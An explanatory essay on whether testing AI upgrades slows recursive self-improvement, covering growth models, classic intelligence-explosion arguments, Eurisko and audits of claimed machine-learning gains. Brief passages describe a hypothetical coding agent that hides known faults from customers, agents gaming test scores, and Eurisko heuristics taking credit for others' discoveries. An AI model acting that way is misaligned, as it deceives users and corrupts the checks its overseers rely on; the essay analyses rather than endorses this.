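# Whether Checking Upgrades for Competence Slows Recursive Self-Improvement

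## What the question is and how the argument runs

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then do more of the work in the next round. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design even smarter machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". One worry is that an AI that rebuilds itself many times might no longer aim at what its makers wanted. A simpler problem is that a change meant to improve an AI system can make it worse at its work while leaving its goals untouched. A person or program therefore has to check which changes help, which takes time and computing power. The question is whether this checking slows the loop and, if so, by how much.

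### One turn of the loop

A turn begins with a proposal, such as a new training method, a different mix of data, or a faster piece of code. Somebody then builds it, which may take an hour of programming or months of training a new model. The changed system goes through a check, which is any test or proof that decides whether it replaces the old one. A proposal is called a candidate until it passes the check, and an upgrade once it passes and goes into use. The next turn starts from the upgraded system. If the candidate fails, the old system stays in use, and the turn has produced at most some useful knowledge.

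A check can make mistakes because the gain it measures can differ from the true gain. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call a check "sound" if it never accepts a change that does not help, and "complete" if it never rejects one that does.

*When AI builds itself*, a mid-2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a test that runs a small version of the whole cycle. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system. The task is to speed this code up as much as possible, and the faster version still has to pass the original tests. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the starting speed on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to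 reach 4 times. Checking takes very little work here, because a clock and a fixed set of tests are enough. Much of the dispute is about how closely the rest of AI development resembles this exercise.

Self-improvement in AI mostly means that companies use today's models to help build successor models. A program seldom edits its own source code, though some agents edit their own instructions, notes and tools while the underlying model stays fixed. According to the *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that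 nearly all of them study loops in which an automatic signal scores the changes and a person still audits the outcome. They add that outsiders can see work inside the leading companies only through what those companies publish.

AISI and Anthropic use the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a loop that needs no people, and Anthropic wrote in its essay that it had not reached that point. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also applies the term to loops in which people do some or even almost all of the work. The wider sense suits a question about checking because a check uses resources whether people or AI run it.

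Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies the changes. They point out that a system can get better at its ordinary tasks without getting better at producing the next improvement. The loop speeds up only if the improver improves, so a check that measures only ordinary task performance can approve a long run of real upgrades that don't speed up the next round.

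### Competence risk and goal preservation

Competence risk is the chance that a change to an AI system makes it less capable. Goal preservation means keeping the system's goals the same through a change. A change can preserve the goals and still make the system less capable, or it can alter the goals without reducing capability.

Anthropic's essay mentions a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging setting. The machinery for making models had stopped working properly, but no person's or model's aims had changed. In the reverse case, a company might train its coding agent further and reward it whenever customers say they are satisfied. The new agent might write better programs but also acquire the aim of keeping customers satisfied, and so hide known faults from them. A test of programming skill would correctly show an improvement.

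Even if an AI could copy its values into a successor without error, it would still have to check whether the successor worked. It would have a reason to check whatever its values were, because a broken successor is no use for any purpose. So careful and careless developers alike have to do the work of checking competence, though a careless one may do less of it at first and more later.

A failure of goals can spoil a check on competence, because an agent's measured gains become unreliable if it comes to aim at high test scores at the expense of good work. Both kinds of failure may also build up from round to round. Anthropic warns that rare misalignment in present models could compound as they build their successors, and Liu and colleagues warn of lost capability and accumulating errors.

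### Slowing, capping and changing the shape of growth

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability rises once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Asking whether checking slows takeoff means comparing the real improvement loop with an imaginary one in which every candidate upgrade is judged perfectly and instantly, using no resources.

Suppose that capability, on some agreed measure, would double every six months in the imaginary loop. Slowing means, for example, that checks stretch each doubling to nine months, so two years of progress take three, but capability still reaches every milestone. A cap is a level that capability never passes, however long the loop runs. A change of shape means that the doublings get longer or shorter over time. If each doubling took half as long as the one before (six months, then three, then one and a half), infinitely many would fit into a single year, and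 the curve would approach a vertical line. Checks that took up a growing share of each round could turn such a curve into steady doubling or something slower.

A standard model, which Forethought discusses, puts this into one equation:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here *A* is capability, *t* is time, *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* sets how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. Growth is exponential when *r* equals 1 and slower than exponential when *r* is between 0 and 1. When *r* is above 1, capability becomes infinite at a finite time. If checking uses a constant share of all effort, it lowers *k*. Halving *k* doubles the time needed to reach any level of capability, but capability still becomes infinite at a finite time if *r* is above 1. If checking takes a larger share of effort as *A* rises, it lowers *r*. A fall in *r* from 1.2 to 0.9 makes growth slower than exponential. A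 cap on capability would require a level of *A* at which the rate of progress drops to zero, which the equation doesn't include. Forethought expects real growth to flatten eventually in any case, and argues that for capability to become infinite at a finite time, the generation time (the time needed to go once round the loop) must also shrink rapidly towards zero.

Checking could cap self-improvement if the loop ran out of improvements that anyone could verify. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes as a law that self-improvement can enter only domains where results can be checked. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), which studies coding agents, concludes that self-modification runs into diminishing returns unless the set of changes an agent can reach keeps growing. Together, the two claims would imply that a loop confined to a fixed set of checkable changes levels off even if better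 changes exist outside it. Both claims are general, and neither specifies how many checkable changes there are.

### The argument that checking slows takeoff

The argument has four premises:

1. Many candidates fail.
2. Telling which ones fail takes time and compute.
3. The cost of checking per unit of gain rises as the system improves.
4. Nothing else in the loop makes up for this.

Suppose that building a candidate takes one machine-day and checking it takes four, that one candidate in ten works, and that each working candidate adds 1% to capability. Each 1% gain then takes 50 machine-days, compared with 10 if checking took no time. In general, the machine time needed per unit of gain is (*b* + *c*) / (*p* × *g*), where *b* is the time to build a candidate, *c* the time to check it, *p* the share of candidates that work and *g* the gain from one that does. The developer can't simply skip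 the checks and adopt all ten candidates. If each of the nine failures makes the system 0.5% worse, adopting all ten leaves it about 3.5% worse overall.

Failures are common, as one would expect in a system that skilled people have already tuned, because most easy improvements are gone and there are many ways to break it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, for example, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This result covers a single target technique, and it measures how far the attempts fell short, not the share of candidates that fail.

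The most direct figures on how much computation checking takes come from *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026). It reports how many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) agents used to improve themselves while working through a series of programming and terminal tasks. In three of the methods tried, testing old and new versions took between 74.8% and 93.6% of those tokens. In one run, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to re-score versions it already had, compared with 182 million on its 89 assigned tasks. The underlying model stayed fixed in all these experiments, so the shares may not carry over to the training of new models.

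Confirming a gain might take more resources as self-improvement continues, for several reasons. Later improvements tend to be smaller, and a small gain is harder to tell from luck. More capable systems work on longer and harder tasks, which take longer to run and to mark. *MetaRSI / RSI2* adds that a loop can run no faster than the changing system can be re-described. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals from strongest to weakest, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and observe that self-improvement has succeeded most where the signal is strongest. If so, a loop that has used up the easily marked problems has to rely on weaker signals or on ones that take more resources to obtain.

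The last premise, that nothing compensates, is the easiest to overlook. It would not matter that checking takes more and more computing power if building needed less at the same pace, if proposals became good enough that few failed, or if the supply of computing power grew fast enough to cover everything. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) gives a reason to doubt such compensation, which is that AI help speeds up research work but does not by itself supply more chips, and every experiment draws on the same limited computing power. Anthropic appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. In the calculation above, building takes one day in five, so even if it were instantaneous, each gain would still take 40 machine-days. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become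 a bottleneck of this kind.

The premises do not all support the same conclusion. If many candidates fail and sorting them takes a lot of resources, checking is an overhead that slows the self-improvement loop. Checking can change the shape of growth only if the resources it requires rise and nothing offsets the increase. For checking to cap growth, there must also be a point at which no available check is worth the resources it uses, or at which undetected mistakes cancel the gains.

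### The argument that it does not

The reply is that even an expensive check can be small compared with the value of an upgrade. A developer runs the check once, while a better training method saves effort in every later training run and experiment. Anthropic describes a project in which Claude agents worked on how a weaker model might supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of computing, which covered proposing and testing all their own hypotheses. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, so this inexpensive testing left part of the question open.

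Checks can also run in parallel. If checking ten candidates one after another takes 50 days on one set of machines, checking them all at once on ten sets takes five. The total computation is the same, but the delay shrinks by nine-tenths, and takeoff speed is measured in elapsed time. This works only while enough machines are available, so Linch's point about limited computing power applies here.

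People need not do the checking either. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates from past records that the reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai service. But checking is a skilled task, and on this view it comes to take less work for the same reason that everything else in the loop does. When the upgrade described earlier was crashing training jobs, Claude found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days. If each check in the earlier calculation took a tenth of the machine time, each 1% would take 14 machine-days, close to the 10 it would take with no checks.

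Finally, a developer can leave out checks whose benefits don't justify the resources they use. Zhang and colleagues compared three check-heavy methods with a simple one of their own. After every four tasks, the agent reviews its failures, rewrites a short note of advice to itself and starts using the note without testing it first. This method matched or beat the accuracy of the other three in all four settings, and on average it used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens. It was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than an agent that never changed, and used 3.6% more tokens. The experiment did not isolate which feature of the method was responsible. A bad note is also easier to fix than a flawed training run for a large model, because the agent can rewrite the note a few tasks later, while the training run may take months to redo.

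The two arguments conflict most directly over whether checking gets easier, though both sides can be right about how much effort a single check takes. If a test comes to take a tenth of the effort while the typical improvement becomes twenty times smaller, each unit of gain takes twice as much effort to verify as before. Skipping checks is worthwhile only where failures are rare, harmless or easy to undo, and even if that is true of the first few upgrades, it may not be true after hundreds.

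## How the classic intelligence explosion arguments treated checking

The first proponents of an intelligence explosion wrote a lot about designing better machines but very little about checking whether a new machine was better. The earliest version of the argument omits checking, and later versions include it only as part of a definition or a single broad term.

### Good's missing step

Good (1965) argues in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses people at every such activity "could design even better machines", leading to an intelligence explosion. The argument leaves out building each design and comparing it with its predecessor, and it does not consider designs that turn out worse.

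A defender of Good can answer that testing a machine is intellectual work too, so a machine that designs better than every engineer will also choose better experiments and read the results more accurately. This is a fair point about skill, but tests also take time to run. If the only way to learn whether a new machine can manage a long project is to let it work on one, even a brilliant tester has to wait until the project ends. The word "could" also means only that the machine is able to design a better one, and it may build several worse ones first.

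### Chalmers, premise by premise

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into numbered premises, which makes it easier to see where a check would have to go. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++.

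In support of the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it much faster by using foresight. But mutations were tested over lifetimes of use, and the harmful ones tended to die out. The argument therefore depends on foresight replacing most of that testing. This is reasonable, though Chalmers doesn't estimate how much testing foresight can replace.

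The second premise depends on Chalmers's definition of an "extendible" method of making AI, which is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is copying a human brain into a computer, because a more exact copy is not a smarter one. If an extendible method produces the first AI, AI+ follows almost automatically. Checking has to be fairly quick for a method to meet this definition, because people could not easily improve a method if its improvements took decades to confirm. To show that the first AI will come from an extendible method, Chalmers argues that almost every program yet written has had room for improvement in several respects. That's true, but programmers can still struggle to find out which of their changes help.

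The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In the formal version, *G*(*x*) measures some ability of a system *x*, and *G′*(*x*) is the highest value of *G* among all the systems that *x* has the capacity to create. If the first AI in the chain exceeds its makers by a factor δ, and *G′* rises at least in proportion to *G*, then

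*G*(AIₙ₊₁) ≥ δ × *G*(AIₙ)

and the ability grows without limit, unless something stops the systems from using their capacities.

The word "highest" assumes a check that takes no resources and makes no mistakes. Suppose a system could build twenty different successors, one of them 10% better than itself and the rest worse. Its *G′* is 10% above its own level, but to gain that 10% it has to identify the best successor. If it adopts a 10% improvement half the time and a 10% loss the other half, two typical rounds leave it at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of its starting level, even though the proportionality thesis holds throughout.

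The burden of checking could fit under two of the obstacles Chalmers discusses. One is a shortage of resources, which Chalmers expects advanced systems to find ways around. The other is diminishing returns, where a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains would level off about 21% above the starting point. Chalmers doubts that returns fall like this, because modest differences in design ability between people seem to make large differences to what they design, as with Alan Turing and the computer. But that example is about having ideas and doesn't bear on how long it takes to find out which ones work.

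Chalmers also describes a "speed explosion", an argument found in earlier work by Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which AI designers double their own speed with every two subjective years of work. Each doubling takes half as long as the last by an outside clock, so infinitely many fit into four years. This works only if the checks speed up along with the designers. If each generation also needs one month of testing by the outside clock, perhaps because people have to try it, a hundred generations take more than twelve years, and infinitely many no longer fit into any finite time. Chalmers does mention Gödel machines, programs that change themselves only after proving that the change helps, but as a theoretical example with large practical obstacles.

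### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the argument into a formula in chapter 4 of the book *Superintelligence* (2014):

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes optimization power as the effort put into making the system smarter and recalcitrance as how hard that is to do. Depending on how the two develop, going from human-level AI to superintelligence could take decades or centuries (a slow takeoff), months or years (moderate), or minutes to days (fast).

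Testing can count as optimization power, because running tests is effort put into the system, or as recalcitrance, because a need for lengthy tests makes the system harder to improve. The choice doesn't change the rate of improvement at any one moment, but it matters for forecasts. Optimization power grows as the AI takes over the work, while it is natural to think of recalcitrance as a property of the problem that doesn't depend on how capable the AI is.

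Here is an example. Let *I* be the AI's capability, starting at 1, and suppose that the AI does all the work, so that optimization power equals *I*. At the start, adding one unit of capability takes three months of design and one month of testing. If testing is work that a more capable AI does faster, recalcitrance stays at 4 and

d*I*/d*t* = *I* / 4

which is exponential growth. If the month of testing is a fixed wait, each unit takes 3/*I* + 1 months, and

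d*I*/d*t* = *I* / (3 + *I*)

Recalcitrance is now 3 + *I*, because a more capable AI wastes more potential work while it waits. Both versions start by adding a quarter of a unit per month. When *I* reaches 100, the first adds 25 units a month, while the second adds just under one and can never add more than one. The first version takes about 18 months to get from 1 to 100, and the second takes more than nine years.

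The second version assumes that the AI tests one unit of improvement at a time. Testing several at once would shorten the wait, and so would larger upgrades. If each upgrade added a fixed percentage to capability instead of a fixed amount, even the version with the fixed wait would settle into exponential growth, and the version without it would reach infinite capability in a finite time. In both cases, the fixed wait leads to a slower type of growth.

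Bostrom's main reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are stocks of unused hardware and unread content, which an AI can draw on only once. A commenter in the online discussion of *Superintelligence 6* concluded that the argument for a fast takeoff has to depend on an enormous rise in optimization power. If so, the argument also requires testing to speed up as optimization power rises.

The formula also cannot represent a fall in intelligence, because the rate is always positive when effort and recalcitrance are positive. An upgrade that makes the system less capable can appear only as a delay.

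### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued with the economist Robin Hanson on their blogs about whether a single self-improving AI could race ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected growth to come from many innovations spread across the economy.

Yudkowsky described self-improvement using *k*, a symbol from nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, *k* is the number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, so a reaction grows if *k* is 1.0006 and dies out if it is 0.9994. In self-improvement, *k* is the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky's example of a low *k* was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If it makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to find a few more speed-ups, its total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%,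 and never passes 25%. Yudkowsky concluded that a program able to rewrite its own way of thinking should "either flatline or blow up", because anything in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

Checking affects *k*, although Yudkowsky did not list it as a factor. Suppose each improvement would lead to 1.05 more, but one in ten of these never goes into use, because a test wrongly rejects it or because testing has used up the resources. Then *k* falls to 0.945, and the chain stops after about 18 improvements on average. If *k* starts at 2, the same loss lowers it only to 1.8, and the explosion still happens. In this model, checking decides the outcome only when *k* would otherwise be close to 1. No one in the debate offered a measurement of *k* for any AI system able to redesign itself.

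Hanson's account leaves more room for checking. He thought that useful insights probably follow a power law, in which many help with a narrow range of problems and a few help widely. In an economy that improves this way, firms and customers test most small changes by using them, and a bad change does limited damage before people abandon it. This testing happens during ordinary work, so the effort it takes is easy to overlook. An AI improving itself in isolation would have to run its own tests or go without them.

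Yudkowsky complained that economists treat innovation as a black box, but withdrew the remark after Hanson pointed to Martin Weitzman's paper "Recombinant Growth" (1998). In Weitzman's model, new ideas come from combining old ones, and the number of possible combinations soon becomes enormous. Growth is eventually limited by the capacity to work ideas up into usable form rather than by the supply of ideas. That work is something like checking, but the theory came up in the debate only as recommended reading.

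### Eurisko

The debate's main example of a program that had improved itself was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in the early 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases", and could apply them to its other heuristics as well as to its task. Lenat's previous program, AM, had looked for interesting mathematical concepts. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM apparently failed because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

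By Yudkowsky's account, most of the conceptual effort in building Eurisko went into representing heuristics so that they could modify themselves without always breaking. Lenat used a special programming language in which a simple change to a heuristic usually produced another meaningful heuristic. This raised *p*, the share of candidates that work, in the formula (*b* + *c*) / (*p* × *g*), so each success needed less checking.

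Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a wargame in which players design fleets of spaceships. Fleets were easy to check, because the program contained the rules and could simulate the battles by itself. Heuristics were harder to judge. Lenat let the program run overnight and reviewed the results each morning, deleting heuristics that seemed invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for winning and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. A participant in *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, an online discussion of the program, recalled heuristics that had done well by getting themselves credited with other heuristics' discoveries, the sort of fault that a program's own scoring can miss.

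Eurisko eventually stopped finding useful improvements. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight, meaning abstract knowledge of where to look, which lets people skip most of a search. Hanson objected that Lenat had his own theory, which had led him to start Cyc, a huge hand-built store of everyday knowledge. Under either explanation, Eurisko may have run out of good proposals, or checking may have failed because neither the program nor Lenat could tell its good proposals from the bad ones. Outsiders could not find out which, because the code did not come out until Lenat's death in 2023, according to a short history of the project by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox.

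### Returns to cognitive reinvestment

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011, and LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also lists a 2014 post by Hanson. Yudkowsky's most systematic treatment was *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which examines the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much extra thinking a system gains by using its thinking to build better or faster minds. He proposed that each side write down a curve of returns and say which historical facts would rule it out. The evidence he considered includes the evolution of the human brain, the growth of computing power and the progress of chess programs.

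Fitting curves to the histories of evolution, computer chips and chess programs accounts for checking better than Good's argument or Bostrom's formula does, because checking was part of each history. Natural selection weeded out harmful mutations, chip makers tested their designs, and chess programmers had their programs play games. A curve that fits the historical record therefore already reflects whatever time and resources checking took at the time.

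Checking may slow AI improvement in a way that it did not slow evolution. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that evolution showed no sign of diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. He reasoned that, under roughly constant selection pressure, the last steps took no longer than the earlier ones, and that the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size. But natural selection tests candidates in parallel across whole populations, without pausing for results. A developer choosing between three successor models, each of which takes months to train, may have to wait for results before continuing.

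Yudkowsky also suggested that the more error-correcting mechanisms a brain has, the more likely a mutation is to be useful rather than fatal. If AI systems develop in the same way, a growing share of proposed upgrades will work, and it will take fewer checks to find each one that does. Paul Allen's "complexity brake" is the opposing idea that progress slows as the number of details to understand grows.

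### Can an AI tell a bug from an improvement?

The most direct argument about checking took place in the comments on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a proposal on the forum LessWrong to rebuild Lenat's program. One commenter, rwallace, dismissed recursive self-improvement as a figment of the imagination. Another replied that intelligence isn't magical, and that if people have any way to tell whether a change to an AI is a bug or an improvement, an AI can run an algorithm that does the same. This commenter suggested that the old version could write the new one, test the parts and perhaps the whole on a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and then shut itself down and start the successor.

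In response, rwallace said that people cannot tell bugs from improvements by pure thought and have to try the program out, and that some of its qualities depend on things outside it. Nobody can write a formal specification of an intuitive user interface, for instance, because what counts as intuitive depends on human psychology. rwallace also described a regress in which the most important ability of version *N*+1 is the ability to create version *N*+2, which includes testing *N*+2 on its ability to create *N*+3, and so on.

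The claim about algorithms is right in principle, but an AI that copies a human procedure also takes on its delays and mistakes. If engineers need six months of user complaints to discover that a change was harmful, an AI that relies on the same complaints will need six months too. It can save time only on the thinking. Where people cannot tell a bug from an improvement, the AI has no human procedure to copy.

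An AI may not yet be able to judge results that people can. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents received the research questions of unpublished machine learning papers and had to design, run and evaluate their own experiments. The researchers who had written the papers graded the work. The agents handled the engineering but did not change course when an approach was obviously failing. The study shows that an AI can run experiments competently and still be bad at judging what their results mean. It doesn't refute the commenter, who claimed only that a suitable algorithm exists.

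The regress is less of a problem than it looks. A university appoints professors without waiting to see how their students' students turn out. The commenter argued similarly that abilities tend to go together, so version *N* can test its successor on programming problems that *N* finds hard to solve but can verify. This avoids the regress but makes the check indirect, because it assumes that skill at problems with verifiable answers still goes with skill at building successors, even in systems more capable than any seen before. Liu and colleagues' distinction between getting better at ordinary tasks and getting better at producing improvements is a reason not to take this for granted. The old version could test the assumption by having the new one build a small successor of its own, but this would add a round of building and testing before each upgrade.

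So rwallace was right that checking needs contact with the world, but wrong that this rules out self-improvement. Another participant suggested building the testing into the product, so that a system keeps adjusting itself while in use. That removes the wait before adoption, but it exposes users to the system's failures.

### What nobody measured

The commenters argued about whether an AI can check its upgrades at all, and didn't discuss how much effort the checking would take. The earlier texts give no figures for this either, or for how often a proposed upgrade fails or a test gives the wrong answer. They also don't discuss whether tests get shorter as the system improves, which made the difference between 18 months and nine years in the example based on Bostrom's formula. Lenat could have collected some of these numbers. A daily count of the heuristics he deleted and kept would have given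 a failure rate for at least one self-improving program, and shown whether that rate rose before Eurisko's progress stalled.

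## How often claimed machine learning improvements fail

Many published improvements to AI models shrink or vanish when other researchers test them under equal conditions. The evidence comes from audits, in which a team tests methods that others have reported as improvements in one setup, against the same baseline (the unchanged system). Audits are the best available evidence on *p*, the share of candidate upgrades that work. The argument that checking slows takeoff holds only if *p* is low.

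### Changes to the Transformer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, and found that most brought no meaningful gain. They built all the changes in a single codebase, kept the training settings almost entirely fixed, and held either the amount of computation or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) close to that of a 223-million-parameter baseline. They measured how well each model predicted unseen text and how well it did at language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

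Several of the helpful changes were small. SwiGLU, a different formula for combining signals inside the network, raised the average language-understanding score from 71.66 to 76.00 without slowing training. Other successful changes made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had developed them in the same codebase that the audit used. To check for mistakes of their own, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. The six who replied all confirmed that the new version was correct.

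Five years later, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer changes and larger models. The abstract mentions 20 modifications, but the results table contains 19 and the baseline. Every model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens of the same text with the same settings. The main measure was the average score on twelve tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. To measure how much scores varied by chance, the team trained the baseline three times with different random seeds, which changed the model's starting values and the order of the text. The scores were 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. A change counted as nominally better or worse if its score was more than two standard deviations above or below the baseline average.

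By that standard, six changes improved the model, by 0.4 to 0.9 points, and six made it worse, by 0.5 to 16 points. The other seven were indistinguishable from the baseline. But some of these differences could be due to chance. If all 19 changes were useless and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the permitted 5% by the number of tests. Only Softpick and HybridNorm still counted as improvements after this correction. Softpick lets the model ignore some earlier words completely, and HybridNorm rearranges the steps that keep the network's internal numbers in a stable range.

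Zhao and colleagues then retrained some of the models at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. That left Softpick as the only one of 19 changes to pass both filters, and the evidence for it is not overwhelming. In a direct comparison of three Softpick runs with three baseline runs, noise would produce a difference this large about 0.5% of the time, which rises to roughly 10% after the same correction for 19 tests.

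However, one success in 19 is probably too pessimistic an estimate of *p*. A strict correction screens out useless changes but also rejects some useful ones, and here a change had to add about 0.6 points to pass. A milder correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted changes, would have kept five improvements. At 3 billion parameters, all seven promising changes that finished training, including Softpick, beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of the seven had been within the noise at the smaller size, and one of those two gained the most.

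The larger baseline was trained only once, so one unlucky run could have made all seven changes look better than they are. But that run would have to fall more than four of the smaller model's standard deviations below its usual level to explain even the smallest gain. Three of the seven changes share a component called QK-Norm, so they are not seven separate discoveries. Still, the results fit a *p* of anywhere from 1 in 19 to 7 in 19 or more. In the earlier machine-day calculation, each 1% gain would take 95 machine-days if *p* is 1 in 19 and about 14 if it is 7 in 19.

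The main objection to both audits is that they did not tune the settings for each change. Every new design trained with settings that suited the baseline, including the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. HybridNorm might well work at 3 billion parameters with a lower learning rate. Narang and colleagues tested the objection on one design, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 configurations. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best reduced the prediction error from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. They also argued that a useful change should not need special settings, and that if settings were the whole problem, more of the changes would have happened to work with the baseline's. Zhao and colleagues added that tuning each method separately would bring back the unequal treatment that an audit is supposed to remove.

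These replies are reasonable for someone who wants a change that works immediately, but weaker for a company willing to spend weeks tuning a method it could use for years. More tuning would raise both the share of candidates that work and the effort needed to judge each one.

### Optimizers and the effect of tuning

Research on optimizers shows how much tuning can matter. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training text, and AdamW has long been the usual choice for language models. A better optimizer would speed up every later training run. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives whose inventors had mostly claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. Unlike the Transformer audits, this study tuned every method, including AdamW. The largest speed-up it found was about 1.4 times, and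 the advantage of the best methods fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The fitted trend implied that Muon, one of the leading alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation for such results in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. A full search for good settings on a large model takes too much compute, so researchers find them on small models and extrapolate. Qiu and colleagues worked out how the settings should change as a model gets wider and deeper. With their rules, Muon and two related optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the advantage quickly vanished. Auditors can therefore reject a real improvement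 if they extrapolate its settings badly.

The gains also seem to hold at much larger sizes. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which about 8 billion are active at a time. Muon and SOAP still beat AdamW, and they worked well with very large batches of text on which AdamW got worse, although the team first had to modify SOAP because its standard form was unstable with such large batches. These results are evidence against a simple extrapolation from 1.2 billion parameters, although the models and batch sizes were different.

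So the candidates were real improvements, but the claims of a doubling were mostly wrong. Muon dates from 2024, and in 2026 researchers were still working out how much it helps and under what conditions. The Chinese company Moonshot didn't wait for the answer before using a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters.

### Why claimed gains disappear

The most common fault is a weak baseline. Several studies compared new optimizers with AdamW at the learning rate published for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, a gain as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers. The SOAP paper tuned its baseline separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to the audit's measurements.

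A weak baseline can mislead a field for years. Metric learning trains a network to place similar items, such as two photographs of the same bird species, close together. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found that many papers reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. When they tuned and tested methods from 2006 to 2019 in the same way, the methods performed about equally well. Some of the low baseline figures seemed to come from a 2016 paper whose version of the contrastive loss used only a small part of the information in each batch. Later researchers kept citing those figures instead of rerunning the method.

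A related fault is unequal tuning, where the inventor tries many settings for the new method and few for the old. Using identical settings for both doesn't solve the problem. The optimizer Lion works best when a setting called weight decay is about 0.6, and AdamW when it is about 0.1, so any shared value puts at least one at a disadvantage. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) found that several papers on pruning, which makes networks smaller by removing parameters, had used badly chosen settings. An earlier review, *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020), gathered results from 81 papers and concluded that, without standard tests, it was hard to tell how much progress the field had made in three decades.

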